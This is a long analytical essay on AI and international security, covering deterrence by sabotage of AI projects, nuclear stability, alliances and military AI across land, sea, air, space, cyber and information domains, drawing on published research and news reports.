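Whether sabotage can deter also depends on detection. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes research by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro on states that try to shift the balance of power by arming. If a rival can see the investment, it can deter the state from arming by threatening war before the new weapons are ready. The danger of war arises when the rival cannot tell what the state is building. This supports the call for inspections, but it also means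 MAIM works best where AI projects are easiest to observe.

#### Thresholds

AI usually improves one model at a time, and no particular release clearly marks the start of superintelligence. Lonergan doubts that states could define reliable signs that a rival was near a tipping point, or make a clear threat against a capability that nobody can yet describe. A state risks attacking a commercial product if it acts early, and acting too late if it waits for certainty.

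Lonergan also questions whether a state that builds a powerful model can quickly put it to military use. If armed forces need years to adopt it, rivals have more time to respond without resorting to sabotage. She thinks it may be easier to deter particular military uses of AI than its development, though threats to the data centres, chips and energy that AI needs might influence a rival's plans.

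#### Retaliation

The victim of sabotage might fight back or rebuild its project somewhere safer. Karl Mueller points out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, that a state could hide its part in a cyber attack, sabotage or even an assassination, though hardly in a large missile strike. The victim could not be sure whom to punish, so its threats to retaliate would deter less. A state might also blame a rival for an ordinary accident.

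Secret sabotage can let both sides avoid an open war, because a government can pretend not to know who did it. But if the sabotage only delays the project, the attacker will have to repeat it or escalate. The victim will probably hide its next data centre, which makes the centre harder to detect and brings back the uncertainty that MAIM is supposed to remove.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja reply that powerful states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone proposed MAIM, and that the right measures could make those threats more stable. This is a fair answer to critics who would do without deterrence, but it does not show that the threats would work. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the MAIM argument into three claims. The first concerns what China would expect to happen to itself, so the argument can fail if China sees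 the danger differently.

Other writers would rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare to withstand its rivals' AI-enabled attacks regardless of who leads the AI race. These measures are useful even if superintelligence never arrives, whereas a sabotage campaign based on a mistaken forecast could cause the war it was meant to prevent.

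### Deception and nuclear retaliation

Edward Geist of RAND, whose 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* examines AI and nuclear war, doubts that AI will let one state see everything another does. According to Lonergan, Geist thinks AI may work as a "fog of war machine" by making military deception more effective. If a state trains software to find mobile missile launchers, its rival can use AI to design decoys and false signals that fool it. The attacker would then be less sure of destroying every launcher, which would help preserve nuclear deterrence.

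A disarming strike has to be almost perfect, because one surviving missile could still destroy a city. If a country has 100 nuclear launchers and an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the attacker has only about a 37% chance of destroying them all (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Mueller, expects mutual nuclear vulnerability to survive even AGI. Nobody can test a disarming strike under real conditions, and the defender can move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect important systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver its warheads. Fearon worries more that AI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

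Lonergan is more cautious, arguing that AI has no single effect on deterrence. Better analysis could help governments understand each other's intentions and avoid unnecessary wars, but only if the data and software are reliable. Autonomous weapons could make threats more believable but promises of restraint less so. Her argument is a good reason to distrust general claims that military AI is either stabilising or destabilising.

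### Whether it is an arms race

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official at the Center for a New American Security, argued in the *Texas National Security Review* in 2021 that military AI competition was not an arms race in the strict sense. In an arms race, rivals respond to each other by increasing their weapons or military spending unusually fast. AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, and it made up only a small part of military budgets.

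Spending has grown since then. The Pentagon's latest request for joint command software was far larger than the one before, but it is still well under 1% of the US defence budget. Rapid growth in one programme does not show that each side is reacting to the other. Kempkey and colleagues nonetheless say arms-race dynamics are already visible, as states test AI in smaller wars and share what they learn. Much of this disagreement is about definitions, because rivals can react strongly to each other's AI long before it takes up much of their budgets.

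"Race" can also describe several competitions at once. RAND (2026) compares national AI competition to a pentathlon of five related races, including developing AGI, turning AI into military power and spreading AI through the economy. A country told only that it is "losing the AI race" may therefore spend money on the wrong problem.

Scharre still thought the competition was dangerous, because governments that believe they are in a race may test less and field unsafe systems. Hegseth's instruction to accept "imperfect alignment" for speed fits this concern. In the RAND and Pennsylvania collection, Miles Brundage similarly argues that fierce competition pushes companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, thinks a long and uncertain approach to AGI could be more dangerous than a quick one, because states would have more time to misjudge each other.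 But she wants the faster race to be transparent, and Brundage gives good reasons to expect competitors to keep secrets.

Competitors can still choose restraint. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study competitors' choices. In the classic prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. When Root adds shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control, cooperation can become possible, because winning is worth less if it brings disaster to both sides.

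### Where the two sides part

Optimists and pessimists can both use Powell's model with different numbers. Optimists can use Fearon's argument to assign a higher value to the losses from war. If nuclear retaliation pushed the two sides' combined losses above 0.5, a state with an even chance of winning would never gain by attacking, because its chance of winning cannot fall by more than 0.5. Pessimists can answer that a state that loses its nuclear deterrent could lose much more than the disputed territory, since its rival could threaten it over anything.

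The main factual disagreement is therefore whether AI could let one state destroy or intercept almost all of another's nuclear weapons before the other found a countermeasure. If it could, fear of falling behind would be a serious reason for war. Otherwise, the state leading in AI might still win conventional battles but could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

They also disagree about what leaders will believe. Mueller warns that fear of a disarming strike could lead a state to attack even if such a strike were impossible. Companies could cause this fear unintentionally. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers saw Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as a sign of American state power. Geist and Fearon give governments good reasons to doubt that AI will let a rival disarm them, but those reasons prevent a war only if leaders believe them in a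 crisis. A government that trusts its own submarines and mobile missiles to survive has less to fear from a rival's AI, even if it overestimates what that AI can do.

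## Two views on what AI does to alliances

Most US allies have no nuclear weapons of their own, so their safety depends partly on whether other countries would fight for them. Some analysts expect AI to make allied military help faster and more certain. Others expect it to give allies new reasons to distrust each other and less time to settle their differences.

### The case that AI binds allies

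An alliance can watch more of the world than any one of its members. Suppose a submarine passes through waters that three countries patrol, and each has a 30% chance of detecting it. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one country detects it is about 66% (1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66). A country that missed the submarine benefits only if it hears about the detection in time, and AI can help by comparing all three countries' recordings as they arrive.

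Dolan's *Integrated Deterrence and US Defense Strategy in NATO and AUKUS* describes one such project, in which Australia, Britain and the United States are developing shared algorithms for their P-8A patrol aircraft. The software analyses recordings from all three countries' sonobuoys, which are floating sensors that listen for submarines. Pooling recordings should help most with rare, quiet submarines, because no single country is likely to have many good recordings of them.

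Allies can also share costs. The same three countries are spending $252 million on six hypersonic test flights by 2028. If they split the bill evenly, each would pay $84 million and learn from all six flights. A trained AI model is even easier to share, since a copy costs almost nothing.

Dolan treats interoperability as part of deterrence. An attacker may hope to finish before the victim's allies have agreed on what happened, and that is harder if they all see the attack at once and have already connected their weapons. Shared sensors also give each ally its own reason to respond. If Russia jammed an Estonian radar that warned Germany of incoming missiles, it would also weaken Germany's defences.

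History supports part of this case. Johnson, Leeds and Wu studied military disputes from 1816 to 2000 and found that states in alliances requiring a lot of peacetime military coordination were 23% less likely to be targets than states in alliances requiring little, according to Rice University's *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015). But *Alliance Institutionalization and Alliance Performance* (Leeds and Anac, 2005) found no evidence that closely coordinated alliances were more reliable once war began.

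Both findings can be true, because attackers may avoid alliances that look well prepared and fight mainly those whose resolve they already doubt. Both studies cover periods before modern military AI, but they suggest that shared systems will do more to discourage an attack than to guarantee help after one.

AUKUS shows that technical ties are different from promises to fight. Its members work together on some of their most sensitive technology, but the partnership contains no promise of mutual defence. The United States has separate defence treaties with both partners. NATO members have promised to defend each other, though their equipment is much less uniform. APARC's *Reassurance and Deterrence in Asia*, a commentary from Stanford University, credits the political scientists Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg with showing that reassurance depends on both resolve and capability. A shared network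 clearly adds capability, but a government can still decide not to use it.

Dolan also warns that a close ally sure of American help may spend too little on its own defence or take risks it would otherwise avoid.

### The case that AI strains them

In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, Lin-Greenberg (2020) argues in detail that AI could strain alliances, though he thinks allies can overcome the obstacles. He begins with unequal resources. In the 1999 air war over Kosovo, many NATO members had few precision-guided weapons or little training in using them, so a handful of allies carried out most of the campaign. AI could divide allies similarly, and the better-equipped countries might complain that the others contribute too little.

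Even the stronger allies worry about keeping up. Watling and Roper quote the head of the British Army telling an American audience in 2019 that "the pacing threat is actually with you", meaning that US forces might modernise too fast for Britain to follow. Policy can also widen the gap. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was blocking allies from using the most powerful AI models.

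Some allies may have the money for military AI but not the public support. In a survey that Lin-Greenberg cites, 72% of Germans and 74% of South Koreans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52% of Americans. Germany and South Korea host large American forces, and their governments could forbid the use of these weapons on their soil. The survey predates the full-scale war in Ukraine, which may have changed some opinions.

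Smaller countries can make up for some of this by specialising. Estonia's expertise in cyber warfare gave it a leading role in shaping NATO's cyber doctrine, despite its small armed forces.

Data may be harder to share than equipment. Allies usually exchange finished intelligence, such as a report that a missile battery is hidden in a forest. To train or run an AI system together, they may need to exchange the original images and signals, in far larger amounts. This raw data can reveal how well a country's satellites and receivers work, including what they miss. Governments also worry about what their allies will do with the data. Turkey, for example, may have used intelligence meant for the fight against Islamic State to target Kurdish forces in Syria.

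Lin-Greenberg suggests secure multiparty computation, a technique that lets several countries run a calculation on their combined data without showing each other what they put in. An alliance could then learn where a likely target is without learning which satellite saw it. However, hiding the data makes false data harder to notice, and an enemy could exploit this by planting some in the country with the weakest network security. The technique also cannot control how allies use the answer.

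Incompatibility between allies' systems is partly a technical problem, because the US military already struggles to combine its own data and an alliance adds more networks and formats. Allies also sometimes have good reasons to keep their systems separate. Watling and Roper found that Washington might fear that hackers could reach American data through a poorly protected allied system, while many allies would not want systems that depended on the United States or sent it large amounts of information. In a Chatham House paper on defence technology and the AI race, Bego (2026) lists the pursuit of "sovereign AI", which a country controls itself, among the trends that could reshape that race. Foreign Policy's *Build Allied AI or Risk Fighting Alone* (2025) warns that allies should prepare to work together now, while each is still building its own AI.

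*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes a way for allies to cooperate while staying independent. They would agree on common rules and interfaces but could run different models, so that no country depended on one supplier. This would help their systems exchange data, though two models might still classify the same blurred shape differently, one as a missile launcher and the other as a lorry.

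Allies have connected incompatible networks before. In Afghanistan, NATO used new intelligence-sharing agreements and a common computer network to let forces from more than three dozen countries exchange battlefield information. That precedent is encouraging, but the Taliban, unlike Russia, could not jam or hack the network. War Room's *THE END OF THE “JUST-IN-TIME” COALITION*, from the US Army War College, also cautions against assuming that allies will learn to work together once a war begins.

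Consultation among allies may be the hardest part to speed up. In the late 1970s, NATO cut its estimate of how long the Soviet Union and its allies needed to prepare an attack from 30 days to 14, leaving its leaders four days instead of a week to choose a response. The alliance gave its commanders more authority to order defensive measures, improved its communications and held more exercises. An AI system may find a target that will be gone in less than an hour, which would leave far less time to consult.

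Leaders would also have to agree on whether to trust the system. In a 2018 survey, 43% of people in Turkey said they trusted AI, compared with 25% in the United States and 13% in Japan. Those figures are old, but large differences between countries would cause trouble even if trust had risen everywhere. Carnegie Endowment's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Disrupt Alliances* (2017) adds that a government could take the blame for civilian deaths caused by a machine it did not control, which might make it reluctant to join a war.

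Finally, an enemy can use AI to forge evidence and turn allies against each other. The Carnegie Endowment describes a fake video in which an allied leader appears to question the war, released just as enemy troops advance. Allies would eventually expose it, but the enemy might gain ground while they were checking. An enemy could also release an altered copy of an intercepted call so that people stop believing the original. Lin-Greenberg expects forged orders to be especially dangerous in multinational forces, where officers may not know each other's procedures. Convincing fakes have become much easier to make since he wrote, but officers are also more likely to suspect them. Calling back on a separate, secure line can expose a false order if there is time.

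### How multi-domain operations sharpen both cases

The US Army's multi-domain operations (MDO) doctrine assumes that the fighting will take place on allied soil. This assumption does not appear in the doctrine's founding document, but its writers readily conceded it to Watling and Roper. In Europe, local troops would take most of the early risk. The Army also aims to cut its build-up there from 140 days to 21, which depends on European ports, roads and border officials. Watling and Roper found that brigade commanders rarely knew how to get their vehicles through a foreign toll road, and that several armies planned to move tanks on the same privately owned trucks.

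This dependence supports the case that allies will draw closer. Europeans have good reason to help American troops arrive in three weeks rather than 20, and Americans need things that only Europeans can provide. Small Baltic navies, for instance, could watch Russian forces from waters that large NATO warships could enter only at great risk. The Baltic states also understand the concerns of their Russian-speaking minorities far better than American officers do, which would help counter Russian propaganda.

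The US Army also needs allies' permission to base long-range missiles on their territory, which could cause serious quarrels. The missiles are meant to destroy Russian railways, ammunition stores and air defences, so Russia would have a strong reason to strike the places that host them. Watling and Roper expected Poland to accept the missiles and Germany to resist, and they feared that a dispute with Germany could also disrupt troop movements across Europe. Germany did agree to host an American long-range missile unit, but Washington reportedly cancelled the deployment in 2026.

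Permission for cyber reconnaissance may be even harder to get. American specialists would want to map European networks in peacetime, including those that run power stations and railways. An ally that agreed would effectively be giving a foreign government a back door into its essential services. If the Americans explained what they were doing, they might reveal tools that work only while secret. If they said nothing and the ally found out, the discovery could damage trust and provoke anger like that which followed Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about American surveillance.

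Disagreement about China makes these problems worse. The US Army designed MDO to face Russia and China at the same time. When Watling and Roper wrote in 2019, Europeans saw Russia as a threat to their territory, but many saw China mainly as a business partner or a challenge to American power in East Asia. European views have hardened since then, and Italy left China's Belt and Road investment programme in 2023, but European and American priorities still differ. *NATO and Emerging Technologies* (2026) finds that Washington develops military uses for new technologies mainly to counter China, and describes growing gaps in technology and threat perception between the United States and Europe.

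Satellite data and targeting software that Europeans share to defend themselves against Russia could also help American forces in a war over Taiwan. A European government might then be drawn into a war it had never agreed to join. The same war could also pull American troops and missiles away from Europe. The reported plan to move some of the US task force in Germany to South Korea shows why Europeans take this second danger seriously. Russia can exploit both fears by telling Europeans that the United States is raising tensions with Moscow for the sake of its contest with Beijing.

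The Cold War offers only limited reassurance. In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, Glenn Snyder argues that fears of entrapment and abandonment are milder when two great powers dominate the world. The United States and its European allies could quarrel during the Cold War partly because neither side expected the other to leave NATO. The United States now faces two rivals and has more reason to shift its forces, so a quarrel is more worrying for Europeans.

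### A strike that needs several governments' consent

Suppose Russia has attacked Lithuania, and a Russian missile launcher in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland, stops to prepare an attack on a Lithuanian port. A Swedish surveillance aircraft spots it. Four minutes later, a shared AI system recommends striking it with an American launcher in Poland. The American commander needs six minutes to check the recommendation, and the missile needs five to reach the target. The Russian launcher will leave after 40 minutes. These times are illustrative.

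The strike would take 15 minutes if nobody else had to approve it. But Sweden shared its data only for warning and defence, so it must approve their use in an attack, and Poland must approve a strike on Russian territory from Polish soil. Both governments consider the request at the same time, and the slower one takes two hours to answer. The missile therefore arrives after two hours and 15 minutes, and the strike fails because the launcher has long since moved. Without AI, the staff might have needed an hour to recommend the strike, and the missile would have arrived 56 minutes later.

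#### Consent in advance

Poland and Sweden could solve this by agreeing beforehand to strikes on any launcher preparing to fire. The missile would then arrive with 25 minutes to spare, but both governments would give up the chance to judge each case. If one recommendation in 50 were wrong and the commander failed to catch the mistakes, there would be about a 45% chance of at least one wrong strike in a night of 30 strikes (1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45). A correct strike could also be dangerous, because some Russian launchers can carry nuclear as well as conventional missiles. The fear of entrapment is that Russia might retaliate against Poland for a strike whose evidence Polish leaders had never seen.

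Research on past alliances suggests that entrapment is less common than people often suppose. Beckley, in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, finds that alliances have drawn the United States into far fewer conflicts than many observers assume. Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2021), in *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?*, find that states in alliances that promise help only under certain conditions have generally been less likely to start conflicts. However, both works focus mainly on whether allies drag in the United States. Poland in this example worries that the United States will drag it in, and a stronger ally is harder to restrain.

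#### Consent case by case

Poland could instead insist on deciding each time whether the launchers may be used. Lithuania would then fear abandonment, because help might come only after its port had been hit. Poland could come to share that fear. If American commanders decided that they could never use their launchers in Poland in time, they would have less reason to keep them there. They might rely instead on ships and American satellites, which they could use without asking Poland, but this would leave fewer American troops in the country.

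Governments can limit both dangers by giving narrow consent. Poland might allow strikes only on certain kinds of launcher, only in a marked area, and only after NATO had agreed to defend Lithuania. The permission could expire each day unless Poland renewed it, and a Polish officer with the power to stop a strike could sit beside the American commander. NATO considered a similar approach for missile defence, letting lower-level commanders shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for political approval. That was an easier case because shooting down a missile does not hit the country that fired it.

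Lin-Greenberg warns that delegation lets junior commanders use force in ways their governments did not intend, and gives enemies more chances to deceive those commanders. The officer in the example would have only a few minutes to notice that someone had tampered with the Swedish data. Advance consent therefore works best when allies have agreed on which targets matter and have tested the system together. Allies that disagree about the war's aims will probably keep more decisions for themselves, however good the software is.

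### What each view predicts

The two views lead to different expectations about how allies will behave:

| Area | If AI binds allies | If AI strains allies |
|---|---|---|
| Data | They share more raw data, including with newer and weaker members | They share finished reports and keep most raw data to themselves or a few old partners |
| Models | The United States gives allies prompt and dependable access | The United States restricts access or attaches conditions, and allies pay for their own systems |
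| Joint exercises | Forces connect faster each year, even under jamming | Forces still rely on liaison officers and manual workarounds |
| Consent | Governments approve more kinds of action in advance | Governments add restrictions on missiles, data and AI targeting |
| Crises | Joint decisions keep pace with events | The strongest ally acts alone or with a small group and tells the others later |
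| Forgeries | Allies expose them quickly and carry on | Forgeries delay decisions or leave lasting mistrust |
| Deterrence | Rivals avoid confronting well-connected allies | Rivals look for the least protected or least willing member |

Some evidence will fit both views. An ally that buys American software may be drawing closer to the United States, or it may have no good alternative. Its behavior during a dispute would reveal more. If it keeps sharing data and Washington keeps providing updates, the software is probably binding the two countries together. If it starts paying for a second system in case Washington cuts off the first, dependence is straining the alliance.

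Observers may also blame AI for quarrels that have other causes. Allies argued about spending, trade and the Iraq War long before they had AI to share. The case that AI strains alliances would be stronger if countries that still cooperated well on aircraft, ammunition and ordinary intelligence quarrelled over AI models and data. If cooperation worsened in all these areas at once, politics would be a more likely explanation than AI.

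## Does an AI lead carry over between domains?

A state that leads in AI might hope to gain in every domain at once, because the same model can search a satellite image, write code and translate an intercepted phone call. But AI can't change the physical limits of each domain, such as how far sound carries in water or how fast a satellite circles the Earth. There is also more evidence from some domains than others. Ukraine and Russia have used cheap drones in combat millions of times, but there has never been a war between armed satellites.

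### Land: drones and jamming

Most small attack drones depend on a radio link. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers by live video, and the link often fails in the last few hundred metres, where jamming is strong or the ground blocks the signal.

Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the MilTech War*, trace how Ukraine and Russia have adapted to each other's technology. In 2022 Ukrainian troops used commercial quadcopters to spot Russian columns 8 to 10 kilometres away, and Russia responded with large truck-mounted jammers. FPV drones, which could strike as well as observe, arrived in early 2023, and jammers shrank that year to devices weighing 1 to 30 kilograms. Drones caused less than 10% of casualties in 2022 and more than 70% in 2025. Jamming also made older weapons less effective, cutting the accuracy of Excalibur guided artillery shells from 70% to 6% during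 Ukraine's 2023 offensive.

The simplest way to avoid jamming is to fly a drone that trails a thin fibre-optic cable, which needs no AI and leaves no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*, reports that these drones now make up 70% of the National Guard's drones in use, up from about a fifth. However, the cable makes a drone heavier and slower, and most Russian models reach only 10 to 25 kilometres.

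AI guidance for a drone runs on a small onboard computer with a camera. The pilot chooses a target, and the software steers the drone through the last few hundred metres even if it loses its link to the pilot. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Ukraine had retrained publicly available models on its own combat data and raised the odds of a hit "three- or four-fold". CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* says that such systems typically do not find, select and attack targets entirely on their own.

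People close to the fighting disagree about how well AI guidance works. Axe (2026) writes in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that it spread to FPV drones in 2025 and largely solved the jamming problem. But a Ukrainian drone operator told Euromaidan Press that the technology was "still raw" and struggled with vehicles moving over rough ground. An industry figure in the same article thought Russia's fibre-optic drones had worked far better than AI targeting. The National Guard's heavy use of cables in September 2026 suggests that they remain the better choice for many short flights. AI matters more for the larger drones that began hitting Russian supply convoys in the spring of 2026, because they can fly about 150 miles behind the front, much too far for a cable.

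The scale of the drone war makes even a modest improvement in hit rate valuable. The Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukraine's output at about 5,000 drones in 2022 and 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025. Ukraine's defence minister counted 819,737 video-confirmed hits in 2025, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026). If Ukraine had flown every drone it made, that would be fewer than one confirmed hit for every five drones. Tripling the hit rate would then do about as much damage as tripling production.

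Greater autonomy could make such counts less reliable. According to Small Wars Journal, a drone working without a data link may leave no video feed or operator's log. It would also send back no footage for training the next version of its software.

Large swarms remain experimental. The Ukrainian company Swarmer trained its software on data from more than 82,000 combat missions, but units using it usually fly only three to eight drones at a time. Ground robots are harder to automate because shelling keeps changing the terrain, but they are still useful under remote control. The Decoder reports that ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, and that Ukraine captured a Russian position that year using only robots and drones.

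Some of this experience already carries over to the air. Ukraine has put AI guidance on interceptor drones that chase Russia's jet-powered attack drones, according to The Strategist. But the transfer takes work. Kostiuk and colleagues explain that developers tune each guidance kit to one type of airframe, that troops cannot swap kits in the field, and that diving on a lorry requires a different algorithm from chasing an aircraft.

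### Sea: drone boats and submarines

Uncrewed boats must stay in contact with operators far beyond the horizon. Finding submarines is a different problem. Water blocks most radio waves and light, so navies have to search mainly by sound.

Ukraine had almost no conventional navy left, but it used drone boats, missiles and aerial drones to disable or destroy about a third of Russia's pre-war Black Sea Fleet. Kostiuk and colleagues describe how Ukraine went from single raids in 2022 to operations by 2025 that used several groups of boats, each with its own task. Some boats carried missiles or launched aerial drones. Russia moved its main warships east from Crimea to Novorossiysk, and Ukraine was able to resume limited grain exports.

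It is hard to say how much of Ukraine's success against Russia's navy is due to AI. Operators steer its drone boats mainly through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and the largest ship Russia lost, the cruiser *Moskva*, sank after a missile strike. The campaign is better evidence for the value of combining domains than for the value of AI. Kostiuk and colleagues conclude that drone boats can deny the sea to an enemy but need conventional warships beside them to control it.

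AI could help more in the search for submarines, by picking out faint engine and propeller sounds from ocean noise. If an underwater sensor can hear a submarine 5 nautical miles away, covering a square of sea 200 nautical miles on each side would take at least 510 sensors. If software doubled the range, 130 might be enough. But the software would then have to recognise signals only a quarter as strong, assuming sound spreads evenly in all directions. In real seas, layers of warm and cold water also bend the sound and create places where submarines can hide.

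Navies do not publish the results that would show whether AI can detect quiet submarines. They also have few recordings of the quietest ones, which is one reason the AUKUS countries pool data from their patrol aircraft. Training a model on thousands of videos of Russian lorries does not teach it what a submarine sounds like.

### Air: uncrewed aircraft and their crewed partners

Fighter aircraft are expensive and carry only a few missiles, and their pilots take years to train. Air forces want uncrewed aircraft to fly ahead of their fighters, carrying extra sensors and weapons. A fighter pilot would give these aircraft tasks, such as searching an area, and onboard AI would handle most of the flying. If a fighter carries six missiles and each of two uncrewed partners carries two, the group can fire ten missiles from three places.

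These aircraft are still far less proven than Ukraine's small drones. The first two prototypes in the US Air Force's programme, built by General Atomics and Anduril, first flew in August and October 2025. That December, a Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat working with a crewed fighter and a radar aircraft shot down a target drone over Australia. The test showed that the three aircraft could share targeting data and destroy a target, but the target did not fight back and nobody tried to jam their links.

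Combat evidence comes from drones, a cheaper part of the air war. NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026) reported in late September that Ukraine had shot down or jammed 84% of Russia's jet-powered drones. Interceptor drones are an important part of that defence, but the figure also covers jamming and other weapons, so it does not measure the effect of AI.

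Ukraine's skill with drones has not given it control of the air. Kostiuk and colleagues warn against treating small drones as a replacement for air power, and attribute their importance partly to the weakness of both air forces. Russia still drops heavy guided bombs from aircraft, and Ukraine's lead in AI-guided drones does little to stop them once they are released. These bombs became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, and researchers credit better satellite navigation equipment, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026). Better navigation receivers can matter as much as better AI models.

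Software for uncrewed fighters may carry over fairly well from one aircraft to another, especially if air forces insist on common interfaces. But the aircraft also need engines, missiles, runways and maintenance crews, which software cannot supply.

### Space: moving targets and a reported interceptor test

A satellite in low orbit passes over any given place quickly. If it passed over a target four times a day and could watch it for 10 minutes each time, it would cover the target for 40 of the day's 1,440 minutes. Continuous coverage would require at least 36 such satellites, and more in practice because their passes would overlap. AI can make each pass more useful by finding a vehicle or ship in the image, estimating where it will go, and pointing the next satellite there, but it cannot supply images of the target when no satellite is overhead.

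Armies already depend on satellites for everyday fighting. Kostiuk and colleagues write that near-continuous commercial imagery, satellite navigation and tens of thousands of Starlink terminals sustain Ukraine's pace of operations. Satellites can also photograph one another, as when the American company Vantor captured images of the Chinese satellite Shiyan-33 from about 50 kilometres away in August and November 2026.

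In late October, between the times those photographs were taken, Shiyan-33 reportedly fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth, the first publicly known attempt of its kind, according to a Reuters report carried in The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026). Three unnamed people described the test, and Reuters could not establish whether the projectile hit. China's state media had said that the satellite, roughly the size of an SUV, was for scientific experiments.

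Some independent evidence fits this account without confirming it. Radar data show that Shiyan-33 changed altitude slightly around the time of the test. Trevithick (2026), in *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor*, notes that the satellite's path also lined up with a reported missile launch from Taiyuan, in northern China, on October 31. Vantor's images show steerable thrusters but no obvious launcher.

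Turning one test into a working defence would be extremely expensive. If an armed satellite is within range of a given launch site only 1% of the time, keeping an average of one in range takes 100 satellites. Stopping ten missiles fired together would take about 1,000, even if every interceptor hit. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, told Reuters that targeting any place on Earth would take "thousands and thousands of interceptors". The United States faces the same problem with Golden Dome, its planned missile defence system. The Pentagon expects it to cost about $185 billion over its first 10 years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over 20.

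Nothing published links AI to the Chinese test. Software could help interceptors tell warheads from decoys and assign each one a target, but they would still need fuel, sensors and secure communications. The US Space Force plans its own first test for 2028. Trump responded to the news by saying that the United States also tests weapons in space and is "leading". But if the reports are right, China publicly reached this step first despite the American lead in AI models, which suggests that such a lead is a poor guide to who will build a new space weapon first.

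A space weapon's effects would spread to other domains more easily than its technology would. Two of Reuters' sources said that US officials also see the Chinese weapon as a threat to satellites. If a country lost its satellites, its troops, ships and aircraft could all lose communications, navigation and surveillance at the same time.

### Cyber: more experts for hire

Cyber attacks have seldom changed the course of a war, even though a lead in AI models should matter most in cyberspace, where computer code is both the weapon and the target. Michael Sulmeyer, who used to run cyber policy at the Pentagon, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) that this is because attackers have struggled to predict what their operations will do, to work within complex secrecy rules, and to find enough experts for sophisticated attacks on a large scale.

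The effects of a cyberattack are hard to predict because the attacker rarely has an exact copy of the target network, and an engineer may have replaced a machine or fixed a flaw since the attacker last looked. Secrecy makes planning harder because generals who are not allowed to know about a cyber weapon cannot include it in their plans. The shortage of experts limits how many operations a state can prepare and keep ready.

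Sulmeyer expects AI to help mainly by easing the shortage of experts, and thinks this will make cyber attacks much more useful strategically. Frontier models scored near zero on expert-level attack challenges until mid-2025 and 60% by late autumn, according to the security firm Irregular, cited in Just Security. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*.

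States have started to use AI in cyberattacks. Lawfare reports that a Chinese government hacking group used Claude, an American model, to automate an attack that compromised several targets, and that activists used it to steal more than 150 gigabytes of data from Mexico's government. Booz Allen (2026), a contractor that sells cyber defence, says suspected Chinese state hackers had reportedly turned autonomous tools on several government bodies in an Asian country by August 2026. An American lead in models does not guarantee a lead in cyber operations, because rivals can use American models too.

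More capacity can partly make up for poor prediction. Suppose a state wants to shut down 12 particular power stations as its troops attack, and each cyber attack has an independent 90% chance of working. The chance that all 12 succeed is about 28% (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). If AI agents let the state prepare attacks on 16 stations, and shutting down any 12 would be enough, the chance rises to about 98%. The extra capacity helps much less if the state needs one specific target, such as an air defence headquarters, or if a single security update blocks every attack.

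Evidence from recent wars so far supports the sceptics. An analysis in Small Wars Journal of Russia's war in Ukraine, Israel's war with Hamas and Israel's conflict with Iran found that hackers had achieved only tactical disruption. *The Missing Grammar of Cyber Operations* (Cardon and Harry, 2026) argues that commanders lack a way to arrange individual attacks so that their effects add up. For example, as Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its hackers disrupted the KA-SAT satellite network, but within about two months Ukraine had received some 5,000 Starlink terminals and restored much of the communications it needed.

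Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts that automation will change the work of the most advanced state hackers least, because they rely on creativity and deception and could expose themselves by moving too fast. Mythos weakens the point about creativity, since it combined several flaws into complex attacks without human help. But finding a flaw is different from hiding in an opponent's network for months and shutting it down at the right moment. So far, the public evidence is much stronger for AI-assisted spying and theft than for AI-assisted attacks that could decide a war.

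### Information: cheap messages and scarce attention

AI makes propaganda cheaper to write and translate. Campaigns still have to get people to notice it, believe it and act on it.

Experiments show that AI can persuade people who are paying attention. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Josh Goldstein and colleagues tested articles based on covert Russian and Iranian campaigns on 8,221 Americans. About 24% of people agreed with an article's main claim without reading it, compared with 47% of those who read the original propaganda and 44% of those who read a version by GPT-3, a model released in 2020. The AI version was also far cheaper to produce.

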